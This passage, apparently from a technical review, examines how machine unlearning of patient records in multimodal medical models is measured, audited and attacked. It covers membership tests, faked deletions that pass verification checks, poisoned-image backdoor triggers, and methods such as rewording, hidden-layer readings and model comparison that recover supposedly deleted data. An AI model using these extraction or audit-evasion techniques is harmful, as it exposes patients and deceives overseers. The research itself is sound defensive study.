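| KL minimisation | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| "I don't know" tuning | 1.26 | 0.58 |
| LLMU | 0.87 | 0.52 |

Gradient ascent scores 0.88, only 0.09 above the model's score with no unlearning. Xu and colleagues also varied the size of the forget set and describe the resulting scores as consistently high. Most are above 0.8, but at the benchmark's standard size, 0.8 is barely better than the 0.79 the model scores with no unlearning.

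On incorrect facts, the top score went to "I don't know" tuning, which had not lowered the forget-set ROUGE at all. It won because its retain score rose from 58.5 to 62.4, and the formula adds any such gain in full. That gain came from further training on the retain set and has nothing to do with forgetting. (The published ROUGE scores actually give 0.54 for this method, not 0.58, but it would still come first.)

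A deeper problem is that the score keeps rising as the forget score approaches zero. Suppose a retrained model matched the fine-tuned one on the retain and test sets and scored 50 on the forget set, because it could reproduce the usual phrasing but none of the names. That model would get 1.00, well below the 1.26 for "I don't know" tuning. The highest score in the study, 1.53, was for "I don't know" tuning in the third round of deletions, where the model scored far below the base model on the newly forgotten patients. Measuring each method's distance from a retrained model, separately on each set, would avoid these problems, but it would require training that model.

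### Calibrating a membership test

After a deletion, membership inference tests whether a record was unlearned or was never in the training data. Hayes and colleagues describe this as a game in which a coin flip decides which kind of record the tester receives, and the tester has to say which it is. If unlearning were perfect, every tester would be right 50% of the time in the long run, but a tester who gets 50% may just have a poor test.

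Testers usually start with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 means little by itself, so they compare it with the probabilities for other records. In one common approach, they take half of the forgotten records and an equal number of unseen ones, find the single rule that best separates the two groups, and apply it to every record in the other half.

A single cutoff for all records fails because some X-rays are much easier to read than others. In a made-up example, Ruth's effusion is easy to see. Models that never trained on her record typically give the right answer a probability of 0.73, and models that trained on it and then unlearned it give 0.88. Another patient, Joan Miller, has a difficult X-ray, and her two figures are 0.12 and 0.27. A cutoff of 0.5 would classify Ruth's record as training data and Joan's as unseen, whether or not the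 model had trained on them. It would do no better than chance, even though each record leaves a clear trace after unlearning, a probability 0.15 higher than in models that never saw it.

Hayes and colleagues use a test called U-LiRA, which compares each record only with itself. The tester trains many models, called shadow models, in the same way as the model under examination. Some of them train on Ruth's record and then unlearn it, and others never train on it. For each, the tester converts the probability *p* of the correct answer to

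$$z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and fits one bell curve to the values from each group. With *N* for the height of a curve, μ for its centre and σ for its spread, the final step is

$$P(\text{unlearned}) = \frac{N(z;\mu_u,\sigma_u)}{N(z;\mu_u,\sigma_u)+N(z;\mu_n,\sigma_n)}$$

where *u* marks the shadow models that unlearned the record and *n* those that never trained on it. In Ruth's case the curves are centred on 2 and 1. If both have a spread of 0.5 and Northfield's model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90, then *z* is 2.2, the first curve is about 16 times as high as the second, and the result is 94%. Perfect unlearning would make the two curves coincide, and the result would be 50% for every record.

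The same calculation detects excessive forgetting. Suppose a harsh method usually lowers the probability for Ruth's X-ray to 0.05. A test that looks only for unusually good predictions would pass the model, but U-LiRA would identify her record almost with certainty, because models that never trained on it give 0.73. Hayes and colleagues describe one line of work that measures success by how many forgotten records the test labels as unseen. A retrained model would usually score below 100% on this measure, because no test labels every unseen record correctly, so a method could beat it by forgetting too much. A test accuracy of only 20% also reveals which records were forgotten, because the tester can reverse every answer and be right 80% of the time.

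To compare the two kinds of test, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 small image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of everyday pictures. They then unlearned 40 different sets of 200 images from each classifier, making 10,240 unlearned models. U-LiRA used 128 shadow models of each kind for every image. Before unlearning, both tests were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, the shared rule's accuracy fell below 55%, which would normally count as near success. U-LiRA generally did better than the shared rule, and on both image classifiers and a language model it showed that many methods gave less protection than they had seemed to, or none.

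An average accuracy near 50% can also hide patients whose data is still detectable. If a test performs at chance for 90 of 100 deleted patients and is always right about the other ten, its accuracy is 55%. Hayes and colleagues found large differences like this between images, partly because some take longer to unlearn than others. They tried a simple way of stopping unlearning at a different time for each image, but it didn't help. With two of the leading methods, more than half of the retained images became easier to identify as training data, so deleting Ruth's data could expose other patients who never requested deletion. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) also argues for judging records one by one, and notes that a forget set is often less than a tenth of the training data.

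A membership test also needs to be run on a retrained model. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) sorts records into unseen, forgotten and retained. On a small text-only model with 70 million parameters, its F1 score for recognising forgotten records was 60.4 after NPO and 71.1 after full retraining. A retrained model was never trained on the forgotten records, so it should treat them the same as unseen ones. The test must therefore be using something else, perhaps the model from before the deletion or a difference between the two groups of records. Without the retrained model's score, nobody could tell how much of the 60.4 was due to NPO. *Forget-MI*'s membership test had the same problem.

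U-LiRA takes too much computation for most hospitals. Northfield would have to fine-tune and unlearn its model a hundred times or more to check one deletion, when fine-tuning it once more without Ruth's record would guarantee the deletion. Its value is in showing researchers how much they miss with tests that need less computation.

### Audit to forget

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A unified method to revoke the private data of patients*, developed a less compute-intensive audit for medical models and also used it to guide unlearning. Their software, audit to forget (AFS), works on classifiers. They tested it on handwritten digits, tissue images, chest X-rays and records of toddlers screened for autism.

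The audit checks whether the model's prediction for each record is correct, whether the model gives the right class a high probability, and whether the probabilities concentrate on few classes. A calibration set from outside the training data helps set the cutoffs at the values that best balance correct acceptances and correct rejections. A record that passes at least one check counts as a member of the training data and gets a 1, and any other record gets a 0. The audit then runs a t-test between this list and an equally long list of ones. It treats a small p-value as a sign that the records were not in the training data.

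This method cannot work for one patient, because the p-value for a single record was 1 whether or not the model had trained on it. For ten digits that the original model had never trained on, the p-value was 0.73, and for a hundred it was 0.074, still above the usual limit of 0.05. Zhou, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't suit individuals, and suggest that hospitals collect requests until they have enough for a batch, which means Ruth would have to wait for other patients to ask.

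To forget a batch, AFS trains a new and usually smaller model to imitate the original on some of the retained data, with a penalty whenever the audit still detects the records to be forgotten. The table gives the results for digits, with small models of the same size. All except the first used 75% of the training data, without the forgotten records. The middle column is calculated from the p-values, each of which corresponds to a particular number of zeros in the list.

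| Small model | p-value, 100 forgotten records | Records that fail all three checks | p-value, 1,000 forgotten records | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 1 | 0 of 100 | 1 | 95.0% |
| Retrained | 0.044 | 4 of 100 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 94.6% |
| Imitation without the audit | 0.32 | 1 of 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 95.8% |
| AFS | 0.001 | 10 of 100 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 94.7% |

Zhou, Li and colleagues interpret the lower p-values as better forgetting, but compared with the retrained model, imitation alone forgets too little and AFS forgets too much. The audit is also no longer independent evidence, because AFS trained the model to pass it.

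The middle column shows a more basic fault. The t-test checks whether *all* the records look like training data, so a few exceptions are enough to produce a tiny p-value. After AFS, 90 of the 100 forgotten digits still counted as members. The audit can therefore certify a batch of 100 deletions when the records of most of those patients test exactly as they did before. This result doesn't show that the model remembers the 90 digits, because 96 of the 100 also counted as members in the retrained model, which had never trained on any of them. Digits are easy to classify, and a good classifier gets most of them right whether or not it trained on them.

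A version for Northfield's model would also need new measures, because the three checks require a fixed list of classes with one correct answer, and a model that writes reports has no such list.

### Formal guarantees

All of these checks depend on somebody having thought of the right test. A mathematical guarantee would cover the tests that nobody has thought of. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, state the usual definition. For every set *B* of possible models,

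$$P(\text{unlearned} \in B) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{retrained} \in B) + \delta$$

and the same must hold with "unlearned" and "retrained" exchanged. The probabilities refer to the chance involved in training. Exact unlearning means that ε and δ are both zero.

For example, *B* could be all the models that answer "Ruth Alder" when given her X-ray. Suppose 1% of retraining runs would produce such a model by luck. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, at most 1.1% of unlearning runs may do so. If ε is 5, the limit is 148 times the retraining rate, which is above 100% and so rules nothing out. In the coin-flip game, the best possible tester for a single record could be right 52.5% of the time with ε at 0.1, 73% with ε at 1, and 99.3% with ε at 5.

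The limit would be very strong if the numbers were small. Answers, activations and the results of later fine-tuning on unrelated data all depend on the weights, so the limit would apply to both the researcher at the partner clinic and the stranger with a login. The second inequality also rules out excessive forgetting.

Such a guarantee is hard to get for a large model. According to Hayes and colleagues, the approximate methods with proven limits don't scale to deep networks. Gradient ascent, NPO, MANU and CHIP are supported only by experimental results. Because the definition describes a procedure rather than a finished model, nobody can determine ε by inspecting Northfield's weights. Experiments can show that a claimed ε is too low, but they can't prove that it is right.

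The definition also covers only the new model. Qian and colleagues point out that unlearning creates two versions of the model, and the difference between them can reveal what the hospital deleted. In one attack they describe, someone with both sets of weights searches for an input whose effect on training would match that difference. Exact retraining doesn't prevent this, because the old model still reflects Ruth's data. If the partner clinic kept a copy of the old model, the deletion may help someone there find her.

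### Can an outsider check?

Ruth can't run most of these tests. She has no retrained model, and if Northfield tells her it has removed her record, she can only log in and ask questions, and the hospital controls every answer she gets.

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, assumes that a dishonest provider can change the training data, alter the logs and fine-tune the final model to pass the checks. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) notes that faking a deletion may take less computation than performing one, which gives the provider a motive. If the provider can predict what the model's outputs would be after unlearning, it can train the model to produce them.

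In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) show that deletion can be faked with little effort. One of their fakes leaves the model unchanged and adds a list of the records it was asked to delete. When a query matches a record on the list, the system returns the model's probabilities for a similar record that was not in the training data. All other queries go to the model. On image classifiers, this fake passed three output-based checks 97.7% of the time. One of the checks was LiRA, the membership test from which Hayes and colleagues developed U-LiRA. For requests to delete a whole class, a second fake that changed only the model's last layer passed 97.0% of the time.

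The fake deletion that uses a list is built much like Bhaila and colleagues' filter for people who have asked for deletion. From outside, an honest filter and a fraudulent deletion can look the same. The simple version of the fake reacts only to exact matches, so Ruth could test for it with a slightly cropped copy of her X-ray. A provider could get around that test by matching near-copies too.

Zhou, Zhu and Liu propose to check the activations instead. Their auditor runs the models from before and after the deletion on the forgotten records and on an equal number of retained ones. For each record, four measurements compare the two models:

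- how far the set of most active neurons has changed
- how far the overall pattern of activations has turned
- how many of the record's nearest neighbours are still the same
- how closely the record still resembles others with the same label

The auditor then shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times to see how large a difference chance alone produces. The deletion passes if at least two of the four measurements exceed that level. This check accepted 94.9% of genuine deletions of individual images. It rejected 99.8% of the fakes and 92.9% of models that had only been trained further on the records in question.

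The check works well against the fakes, but it establishes less than Ruth wants to know. It detects that something happened to the right records, and it accepted approximate methods almost as often as full retraining. When the researchers removed only three quarters of the requested images, it passed the deletion 64.7% of the time. The requests covered a tenth of the training data. With one forgotten record and one retained record, the labels can be assigned in only two ways, so shuffling them could never show that Ruth's result was more than chance. The researchers leave generative and multimodal models to future work.

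The auditor must also be sure they are examining the right model. Zhou, Zhu and Liu assume that the activations come from the submitted model, and they don't address whether the hospital uses that model. Other schemes depend on similar trust. In *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024), a trusted third party obtains the model and tries to recover the record from it, ideally both before and after the deletion. Failing to recover Ruth's record after the deletion proves nothing if the attempt would also have failed before it. Some methods plant a marker in the data before training and look for its effect later, but they can't check the deletion of Ruth's record because nobody planted a marker in it in March 2024.

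Even access to more than the model's outputs may not be enough. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) sorted existing verification strategies into two types in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, and designed dishonest procedures that pass both while keeping the information. A regulator could still inspect Northfield's computers and watch the retraining, which would be much harder to fake than a set of answers. The check on activations is more awkward because Northfield has to keep the old model and Ruth's record, the two things she wanted it to get rid of, until the auditor has finished.

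## What questions and internal readings still recover

An auditor has to show that no trace of Ruth remains, but an attacker needs only one approach that still works. Many approaches leave the model's weights unchanged. Some need only a login, while others need access to the model's activations or a copy of the model from before unlearning.

### Rewording the question

Most unlearning methods train on particular questions and answers, so an obvious test is to ask for the same information differently. Wu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 reword MedForget's questions and replaced each X-ray with a computer-generated view of the same chest, turned 15 or 30 degrees to one side. The correct answers stayed the same. The table gives generation scores for the original questions, then for the reworded ones.

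| Model | Section | Study | Patient | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.7 / 54.6 | 97.6 / 51.6 | 99.2 / 64.3 | 98.1 / 59.6 |
| NPO | 55.7 / 54.2 | 44.6 / 41.7 | 45.3 / 41.1 | 44.7 / 38.5 |
| CHIP | 51.8 / 46.9 | 39.6 / 35.0 | 41.7 / 33.7 | 38.6 / 32.0 |
| Retrained | not reported | not reported | not reported | 19.1 / 19.8 |

When the task was to delete single sections of reports, NPO lowered the score on the original questions by 43 points and the score on the reworded ones by 0.4. Before unlearning, the model scored 44 points higher on the original questions because their exact wording cued the exact answers. NPO removed little beyond that advantage. A hospital that tested only the original questions would have seen a large drop, but someone who reworded them could still get about as much from the model as before the deletion.

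Some of the remaining 54.2 comes from the X-ray and the report sections the model was allowed to keep, rather than from memory of the deleted sections. Only a retrained model would show how much, and the one retrained model is for the institution level. It scores about the same on both kinds of question, as a model with no memory of the wording should. At that level, forgetting did carry over to new wordings. NPO closed 53% of the gap between the fine-tuned model's score on reworded questions and the retrained model's, and CHIP closed 69%. *AMNESIA* (2026), another medical benchmark, also reports that models forget the specific questions while the patient's information stays available through others.

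MedForget changes the wording and the image together, so it can't show which matters more. Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, tested them separately. Their benchmark, UnLOK-VQA, has 500 questions about everyday pictures, and answering them requires outside knowledge. The researchers used a small LoRA edit to one layer to delete facts that LLaVA-1.5-7B had learned in its original training. The attacker gets 20 guesses and succeeds if any is right. This limit is generous, but a real attacker can also ask many times and follow up several candidates.

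After deletion by gradient ascent, changing the image recovered 32.0% of the answers, rewording the question recovered 39.0%, and doing both recovered 45.5%. The advantage of combining them is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists 46.3% for rewording alone. Adding simple rewordings to the deletion lowered the combined attack's success to 32.2%. Patil and colleagues found that this helped against every type of reworded question they tried, whereas training on altered images helped only against images altered in the same way. Northfield could add rewordings of its questions about Ruth to the forget set with little effort.

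Rewording a question can also make a method look better than it is. Lin and colleagues did this in their celebrity test, where the model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had to forget three people out of ten. Their forgetting score is the percentage of answers that do not name the person. RMU, a method that scrambles the activations for forgotten material at one layer, scored 54.0 on the original question and 98.0 on a reworded one. But on the reworded question the model had mostly stopped naming anyone, and it named the seven other people in only 4.1% of their photographs, down from 40.6%.

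### Offering the answer

A model that no longer writes the deleted answer may still pick it from a list. After CHIP, multiple-choice accuracy on the deleted institutions stayed almost 30 points above the retrained model's. When the questions were reworded, accuracy was still 99.2% or higher after every method, compared with 73.1% for the retrained model. MedGemma-4B showed the same pattern.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to weak leftover signals. In a made-up example, unlearning lowers the probability of "Alder" from 0.9 to 0.002, so the model almost never prints the name. If a list contains "Alder" and three other surnames with a probability of 0.0001 each, "Alder" is still 20 times as likely as any of the others, and software that picks the most likely option will pick "Alder".

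To pass this test, the method would have to make "Alder" no more likely than the other names. Neither gradient ascent nor NPO optimizes for that, because neither compares the probability of the recorded answer with the probabilities of the alternatives.

The attacker needs to have the right answer on his list. A stranger who has never heard of Ruth can't find her this way, but a colleague who already suspects she has a particular illness could confirm it. MedForget's multiple-choice questions cover only the content of reports, so they don't test whether an attacker could identify a patient from a list of names.

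Lin and colleagues asked their unlearned models yes-or-no questions about whether a photograph showed a particular person, and counted any answer other than yes as forgetting. They also repeated the open question with a one-sentence hint about the person's career. In each cell below, the first number is the forgetting score for the three people to be forgotten, and the second is the percentage of correct answers about the other seven.

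| Model | Open question | Yes or no | Open question with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 22.7 / 81.1 | 2.0 / 99.1 | 10.3 / 95.0 |
| SimNPO | 99.7 / 0.9 | 15.3 / 46.6 | 99.3 / 1.3 |
| RMU | 54.0 / 40.6 | 23.3 / 94.3 | 20.7 / 79.9 |
| SLUG | 95.7 / 21.3 | 11.3 / 95.0 | 67.3 / 57.9 |
| MMUnlearner | 100 / 86.9 | 59.0 / 99.3 | 100 / 96.7 |
| HFRU | 99.7 / 99.1 | 96.0 / 99.4 | 99.7 / 99.9 |

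After unlearning with SimNPO, the NPO variant without a reference model, the model answered yes to the yes-or-no question for about 85% of the three people's photographs. The forgetting score on this question was 15.3, down from the 99.7 that had suggested the three people were completely erased.

This is weaker evidence of recognition than it looks, because the question always contained the right name. A model that answered yes to every question would score zero for forgetting and 100% on the other seven people, and SLUG's results are close to that. SimNPO's model answered yes for fewer than half of the photographs of people it was supposed to recognize, so it wasn't simply agreeing every time. But it may have been responding to the three names rather than the faces. Asking about the same photographs with wrong names would have shown whether the models recognized the faces.

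HFRU's result is easier to interpret because its model answered yes for 99.4% of photographs of retained people and 4% of those of forgotten people, so it must have distinguished the two groups. HFRU trains only the vision encoder, first to break the link between a face and its name and then to replace the name with a more general description. Lin and colleagues argue that methods aimed at the language model mostly suppress the name as a word, and that a question containing the name gets around this. They also developed HFRU, so an independent test would be useful. HFRU may not suit Northfield if the encoder stayed fixed during fine-tuning.

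### What the written reasoning gives away

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the hospital's system displays this reasoning, the stranger with a login can read it. A model might answer "I cannot identify this patient" after several sentences that discuss Ruth by name.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built a benchmark for this problem. They took MLLMU-Bench, with its invented people and portraits, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a chain of reasoning for each question. After unlearning, they search the model's own reasoning for the forgotten detail in two ways. A text search finds exact matches, such as "Japan" when the person's country of residence should be gone. Gemini then judges whether the reasoning implies the detail, as "He lives in Tokyo" does. The leakage score gives equal weight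 to both:

$$\text{leakage} = 0.5 \times \text{share with an exact match} + 0.5 \times \text{share that implies it}$$

This average can understate the problem. If every chain of reasoning included "Tokyo" and none included "Japan", the score would be only 50%, even though a reader could infer the country from each one.

The methods designed for multimodal models changed the final answers but left substantial leakage in the reasoning. Methods designed for text-only reasoning models leaked less but badly damaged the reasoning, which could become repetitive and incoherent. *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same kind of leak on other benchmarks. It also reports that some methods lead the model to substitute identities and personal details that nothing in the image supports. In a hospital, such a model could attach another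 patient's name to Ruth's X-ray.

Neither work uses patient records, and medical reasoning would be harder to score. Reasoning about Ruth's X-ray should mention the visible effusion, so a search for every detail in her report would wrongly count that as a leak. A fair test would look only for details that the image can't show, such as her name and the date.

Northfield could hide the reasoning from its users, but the researcher with the weights could still generate it. He could also run the model without two of the proposed remedies, because they don't change the weights. Li, Yao and colleagues steer the activations while the model runs, and *LEMUR* (2026) redirects the reasoning as the model generates it.

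### Adding what the attacker already knows

Ruth's former colleague can put facts about her into his question. Wu and colleagues simulate someone like him by asking an unlearned model to write out a deleted section of a report. They first give it the study's identifier, then add the patient's name, and finally the institution. The generation score was between 36 and 47 when the model had deleted only sections or studies, and between 33 and 41 when it had deleted whole patients or institutions. CHIP had the lowest scores, down to 32.5. They conclude that deleting at a higher level protects better against this attack.

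However, the test has no baseline. The researchers list a version of the question without any identifiers but don't report a score for it, or for a retrained model, so it's unclear whether the identifiers helped the attacker. In the main experiment, models that had deleted sections scored between 51.8 and 55.7 on direct questions without these identifiers, higher than any score in the reconstruction test. The questions differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign that including a name helps recover a deleted report.

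The advantage of higher-level deletion is also uncertain. A model that has deleted one section still retains the rest of that report, as intended. Models that had deleted institutions were also more damaged overall than those that had deleted only sections. Either difference could lower the reconstruction score for higher-level deletion even if those models had not forgotten more effectively. The experiment by Ronaghi and colleagues on family-practice notes included the control missing here, a group of similar patients whose notes the model had never been trained on.

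Lin and colleagues gave the model hints that described the person's career without a name, for example as a veteran football coach. With a hint, RMU's forgetting score fell from 54.0 to 20.7, meaning the model named the forgotten people in 79% of their photographs instead of 46%. But hints also raised the original model's naming rate for these people, before any unlearning, from 77% to 90%, so part of RMU's 33-point increase comes from the information in the hint. The original model had less room to improve, so subtracting its 13 points wouldn't measure exactly how much the hint brought back.

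The researchers suggest that a hint prepares the language model to expect a certain kind of person, and that even a weakened signal from the face is then enough to complete the match. They didn't try the hints with no photograph or with somebody else's, so they can't rule out that the model sometimes guessed from the hint alone. Gradient ascent and NPO resisted the hints almost perfectly, but only because their models could hardly name anyone. MMUnlearner and HFRU resisted them and still named nearly all the retained people. (For most methods, further training on the forgotten photographs brought back more than hints did.)

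Public figures are also easier targets for this attack. The model was probably trained on many accounts of a football coach's career, whereas Northfield's model was trained on one report about Ruth. A hint about her could work only through facts that training linked to her name, such as the hospital, the month or the effusion, and many other patients also have an effusion.

### Reading the hidden layers

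A researcher who has the model's weights can examine its internal activations as well as its output. The model normally calculates token probabilities only from the activations of its last layer. A technique called the logit lens applies the same output step to earlier layers, which shows roughly what the model would have output if it had stopped there. In an unlearned MedGemma, the name "Alder" might have a probability of 0.3 after layer 25 and almost none after layer 34, the last one. That would mean the later layers suppress a name that the earlier ones still produce.

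Patil and colleagues used this technique on UnLOK-VQA in several ways. One collects the most likely tokens at each layer, and another looks for tokens whose probability changes sharply from one layer to the next. They tested six ways of deleting a fact. The table compares how often 20 guesses included the deleted answer with how much that answer's probability fell on the original question, a common measure of successful deletion.

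| Deletion method | Likeliest tokens | Sharp changes | Reworded question and changed image | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 30.0% | 29.6% | 45.5% | 95.6% |
| Gradient ascent with rewordings | 15.9% | 19.5% | 32.2% | 97.4% |
| Training on "I don't know" | 77.7% | 93.0% | 78.9% | 96.5% |
| Training on a false answer | 42.3% | 47.7% | 48.5% | 89.5% |
| Making hidden layers uncertain | 18.5% | 18.1% | 43.1% | 88.3% |
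| Suppressing the answer in hidden layers | 3.6% | 13.3% | 15.7% | 99.9% |

Training on "I don't know" looks excellent in the last column but is the worst method in every other column. The old answer can still rank just below the new reply, where an attacker with 20 guesses can find it. The same kind of tuning had the best efficiency score for private details on MLLMU-Med, but MLLMU-Med measured only the printed answers.

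The best defence trains the model to keep the deleted answer out of the most likely tokens, both at chosen hidden layers and in the final output. The first attack searches those same tokens, so the 3.6% is low partly because the defence was trained against that kind of search. The search for sharp changes still found 13.3% of the answers, and the combined rewording found 15.7%. The defence lowered accuracy on random other questions by only about 3 percentage points.

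The edit also has to be made in the right place. When the researchers applied this defence to the projector instead of a language layer, the combined rewording attack succeeded 57.3% of the time. They infer that the facts are mostly in the language model. This is plausible for general knowledge, much of which LLaVA's language model had learned from text before it received any images. The link between Ruth's X-ray and her name is different, because Northfield's fine-tuning created it and may also have trained the projector.

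The 13-billion-parameter model resisted both kinds of attack better than the 7-billion-parameter version after gradient ascent. But larger medical models also copy more of their training data, so this result alone isn't a good reason for a hospital to choose a larger model.

None of these numbers come from patient data, and hidden-layer readings would be harder to interpret for a medical record. With Ruth's film as input, a retrained model would probably also have "effusion" in its hidden layers. Her name would be better evidence, but the logit lens shows one token at a time and a name can take several. Finding the common word "Ruth" among 20 candidates would prove very little unless it turned up more often than in a retrained model. A small classifier trained on the activations needs the same comparison, because it can learn to separate deleted records from others by any difference between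 them, such as the type of scanner.

The internal comparison is still worth making because outputs alone can't settle whether the data are gone. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) proves that no test of the outputs can show this for ordinary networks trained by gradient descent. It also tests an image classifier trained partly on poisoned pictures, which contain a hidden trigger that makes the classifier give a wrong label. Only 10% of the poisoned pictures were known, and retraining without them left the trigger working 76% to 100% of the time because the rest were still in the data. Editing one layer lowered this to between 1.5% and 7.8%. The edited network's outputs were much cleaner than the retrained network's, but its earlier layers still contained the trigger.

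### Comparing the old model with the new one

Even a model with no trace of Ruth can help someone find her if he also has the old model. In the simplest case, her former colleague asked about the X-ray before the deletion and saved the answer. If he asks again afterwards and the model no longer gives her name, he can infer that the hospital has probably removed her record.

*Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a comparison can also recover text. The attacker has both versions of a language model, or has saved the old one's token probabilities, and knows the first half of each deleted passage. He looks for words whose probability is much higher under the old model than under the new one. If the probability of "Alder" falls from 0.3 to 0.0001 while that of "Miller" stays at 0.4, the drop suggests that the deleted word was "Alder", even though the old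 model would have printed "Miller".

The new models in this experiment were retrained from the base model without the deleted tenth of the data, so the deletion was exact. The table shows how often the attacker recovered the second half of a passage word for word.

| Model and benchmark | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, MUSE | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Phi-1.5, *TOFU* | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
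| Phi-1.5, WMDP | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, MUSE | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, *TOFU* | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, WMDP | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Retraining worked very well against anyone who had only the new model. The old model would have leaked even without any deletion, so the harm added by deletion is the difference between the last two columns. For Phi-1.5, deletion roughly doubled or tripled the number of exact matches. For Llama 2, the increase was between 2.5 and 5.4 percentage points. The increase was smaller when the old model had trained for more passes, because it then leaked more by itself.

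Wu, Pang and colleagues also report that the attack works on simulated medical records, though these contain only text. The share of the data they deleted made little difference to the results on MUSE. This suggests that Northfield couldn't protect Ruth much by waiting to delete many patients' records at once, although the experiment didn't compare deleting one record with deleting a batch.

The evidence for images comes from classifiers. Qian and colleagues retrained a chest X-ray classifier without some of its images and tested whether an attacker could tell which ones had been deleted. A basic attack using only the old model was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The best attack compared the old and retrained models and was right 81% of the time, using only their predicted labels, not the probabilities. An older comparison method with the same access did no better than chance,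 so the risk depends heavily on the attacker's skill.

They also tried to reconstruct the deleted X-rays from the two versions of a small network. They measured success by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two images whose pixel values follow the same pattern. A baseline without the new model reached 0.50, the best attack using both sets of weights reached 0.95, and an attack using only the output probabilities reached 0.92. Chest X-rays look much alike, so a blurred average film might also score well, but the benchmark doesn't test one. The scores therefore don't show that a doctor could recognise Ruth's effusion in a reconstruction. Nobody has shown that such a reconstruction works on a multimodal language model with billions of weights.

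*Forgetting by Rewriting* reports a similar leak from simple models whose weights come from formulas instead of gradual training. In all 2,400 deletion requests, a low-compute update gave the same model as retraining, up to rounding error. Comparing the models from before and after deletion still revealed which records had been deleted, with an AUC between 0.89 and 0.98.

Defences against these comparisons had limited effect in Qian and colleagues' tests. Northfield can destroy its own copies of the old model and stop showing token probabilities to users, but it can't recall the copy at the partner clinic or the answers people have already saved.

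## What further fine-tuning brings back

In relearning experiments, researchers fine-tune an unlearned model and check whether the forgotten facts come back. If a little fine-tuning restores facts that were not in the fine-tuning data, those facts must still have been in the weights.

### Telling recall from new learning

Training the model on Ruth's own record would teach it her name again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by using facts that nobody could guess from one another. They unlearn all the facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them, and test it on the rest. Similarly, a hospital that had deleted five unrelated patients' records from its model could retrain it on four of them and ask about the fifth.

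They tried this on Llama 3 8B, a text-only model, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. They measured

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

on the held-back facts. For facts from the model's original training, such as the years of historical events, the rate was at least 88% after gradient difference, RMU (which scrambles activations) and training on wrong answers.

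Retraining could itself give away the answers to the held-back questions, so the test needs a control. Deeb and Roger used invented people with random birth years. After the same retraining, a model that had never seen any of these people got at most 31.2% of the held-back questions right, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

The result for these invented birthdays is more encouraging for Northfield, whose model also learned Ruth's name through fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers stayed below 35%. If the original model still answered nearly every question correctly, that means an accuracy of at most about 35%, little more than the control. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts.

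The researchers also checked that the retraining test can recover facts known to remain in the model. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other forgotten birthdays brought it back to 83%. A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, because retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model.

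Medical facts are rarely impossible to guess. Any model that gets better at reading X-rays will describe Ruth's effusion better, whether or not it has seen her record. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, handle this by giving a retrained model the same further training and subtracting its improvement:

$$\text{excess recovery} = (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}) - (R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}})$$

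*U* is the unlearned model's score on the forgotten facts and *R* is the retrained model's. Suppose training on new patients raises *U* on Ruth's questions from 20 to 60, and *R* from 20 to 45. Then only 15 of the 40 points *U* gained are evidence that some of her record had remained in the unlearned model.

### Retraining on the forgotten photographs

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models on photographs of the three celebrities the models were supposed to have forgotten. The original model, before unlearning, generated the training answers, so most of the examples contained the right name. The table shows results for questions that asked directly for a person's name. Each cell gives the forgetting score for the three celebrities, then the percentage of correct answers about the seven others.

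| Method | No retraining | 1% of the photographs | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG | 95.7 / 21.3 | 13.0 / 82.0 | 3.3 / 89.4 | 3.0 / 59.7 | 3.0 / 35.7 |
| RMU | 54.0 / 40.6 | 22.3 / 73.9 | 7.7 / 86.1 | 8.0 / 46.0 | 15.0 / 21.1 |
| HFRU | 99.7 / 99.1 | 84.3 / 99.9 | 92.0 / 99.4 | 3.3 / 47.0 | 1.3 / 21.9 |
| MMUnlearner | 100 / 86.9 | 99.7 / 85.9 | 100 / 98.0 | 54.7 / 87.9 | 15.7 / 31.9 |

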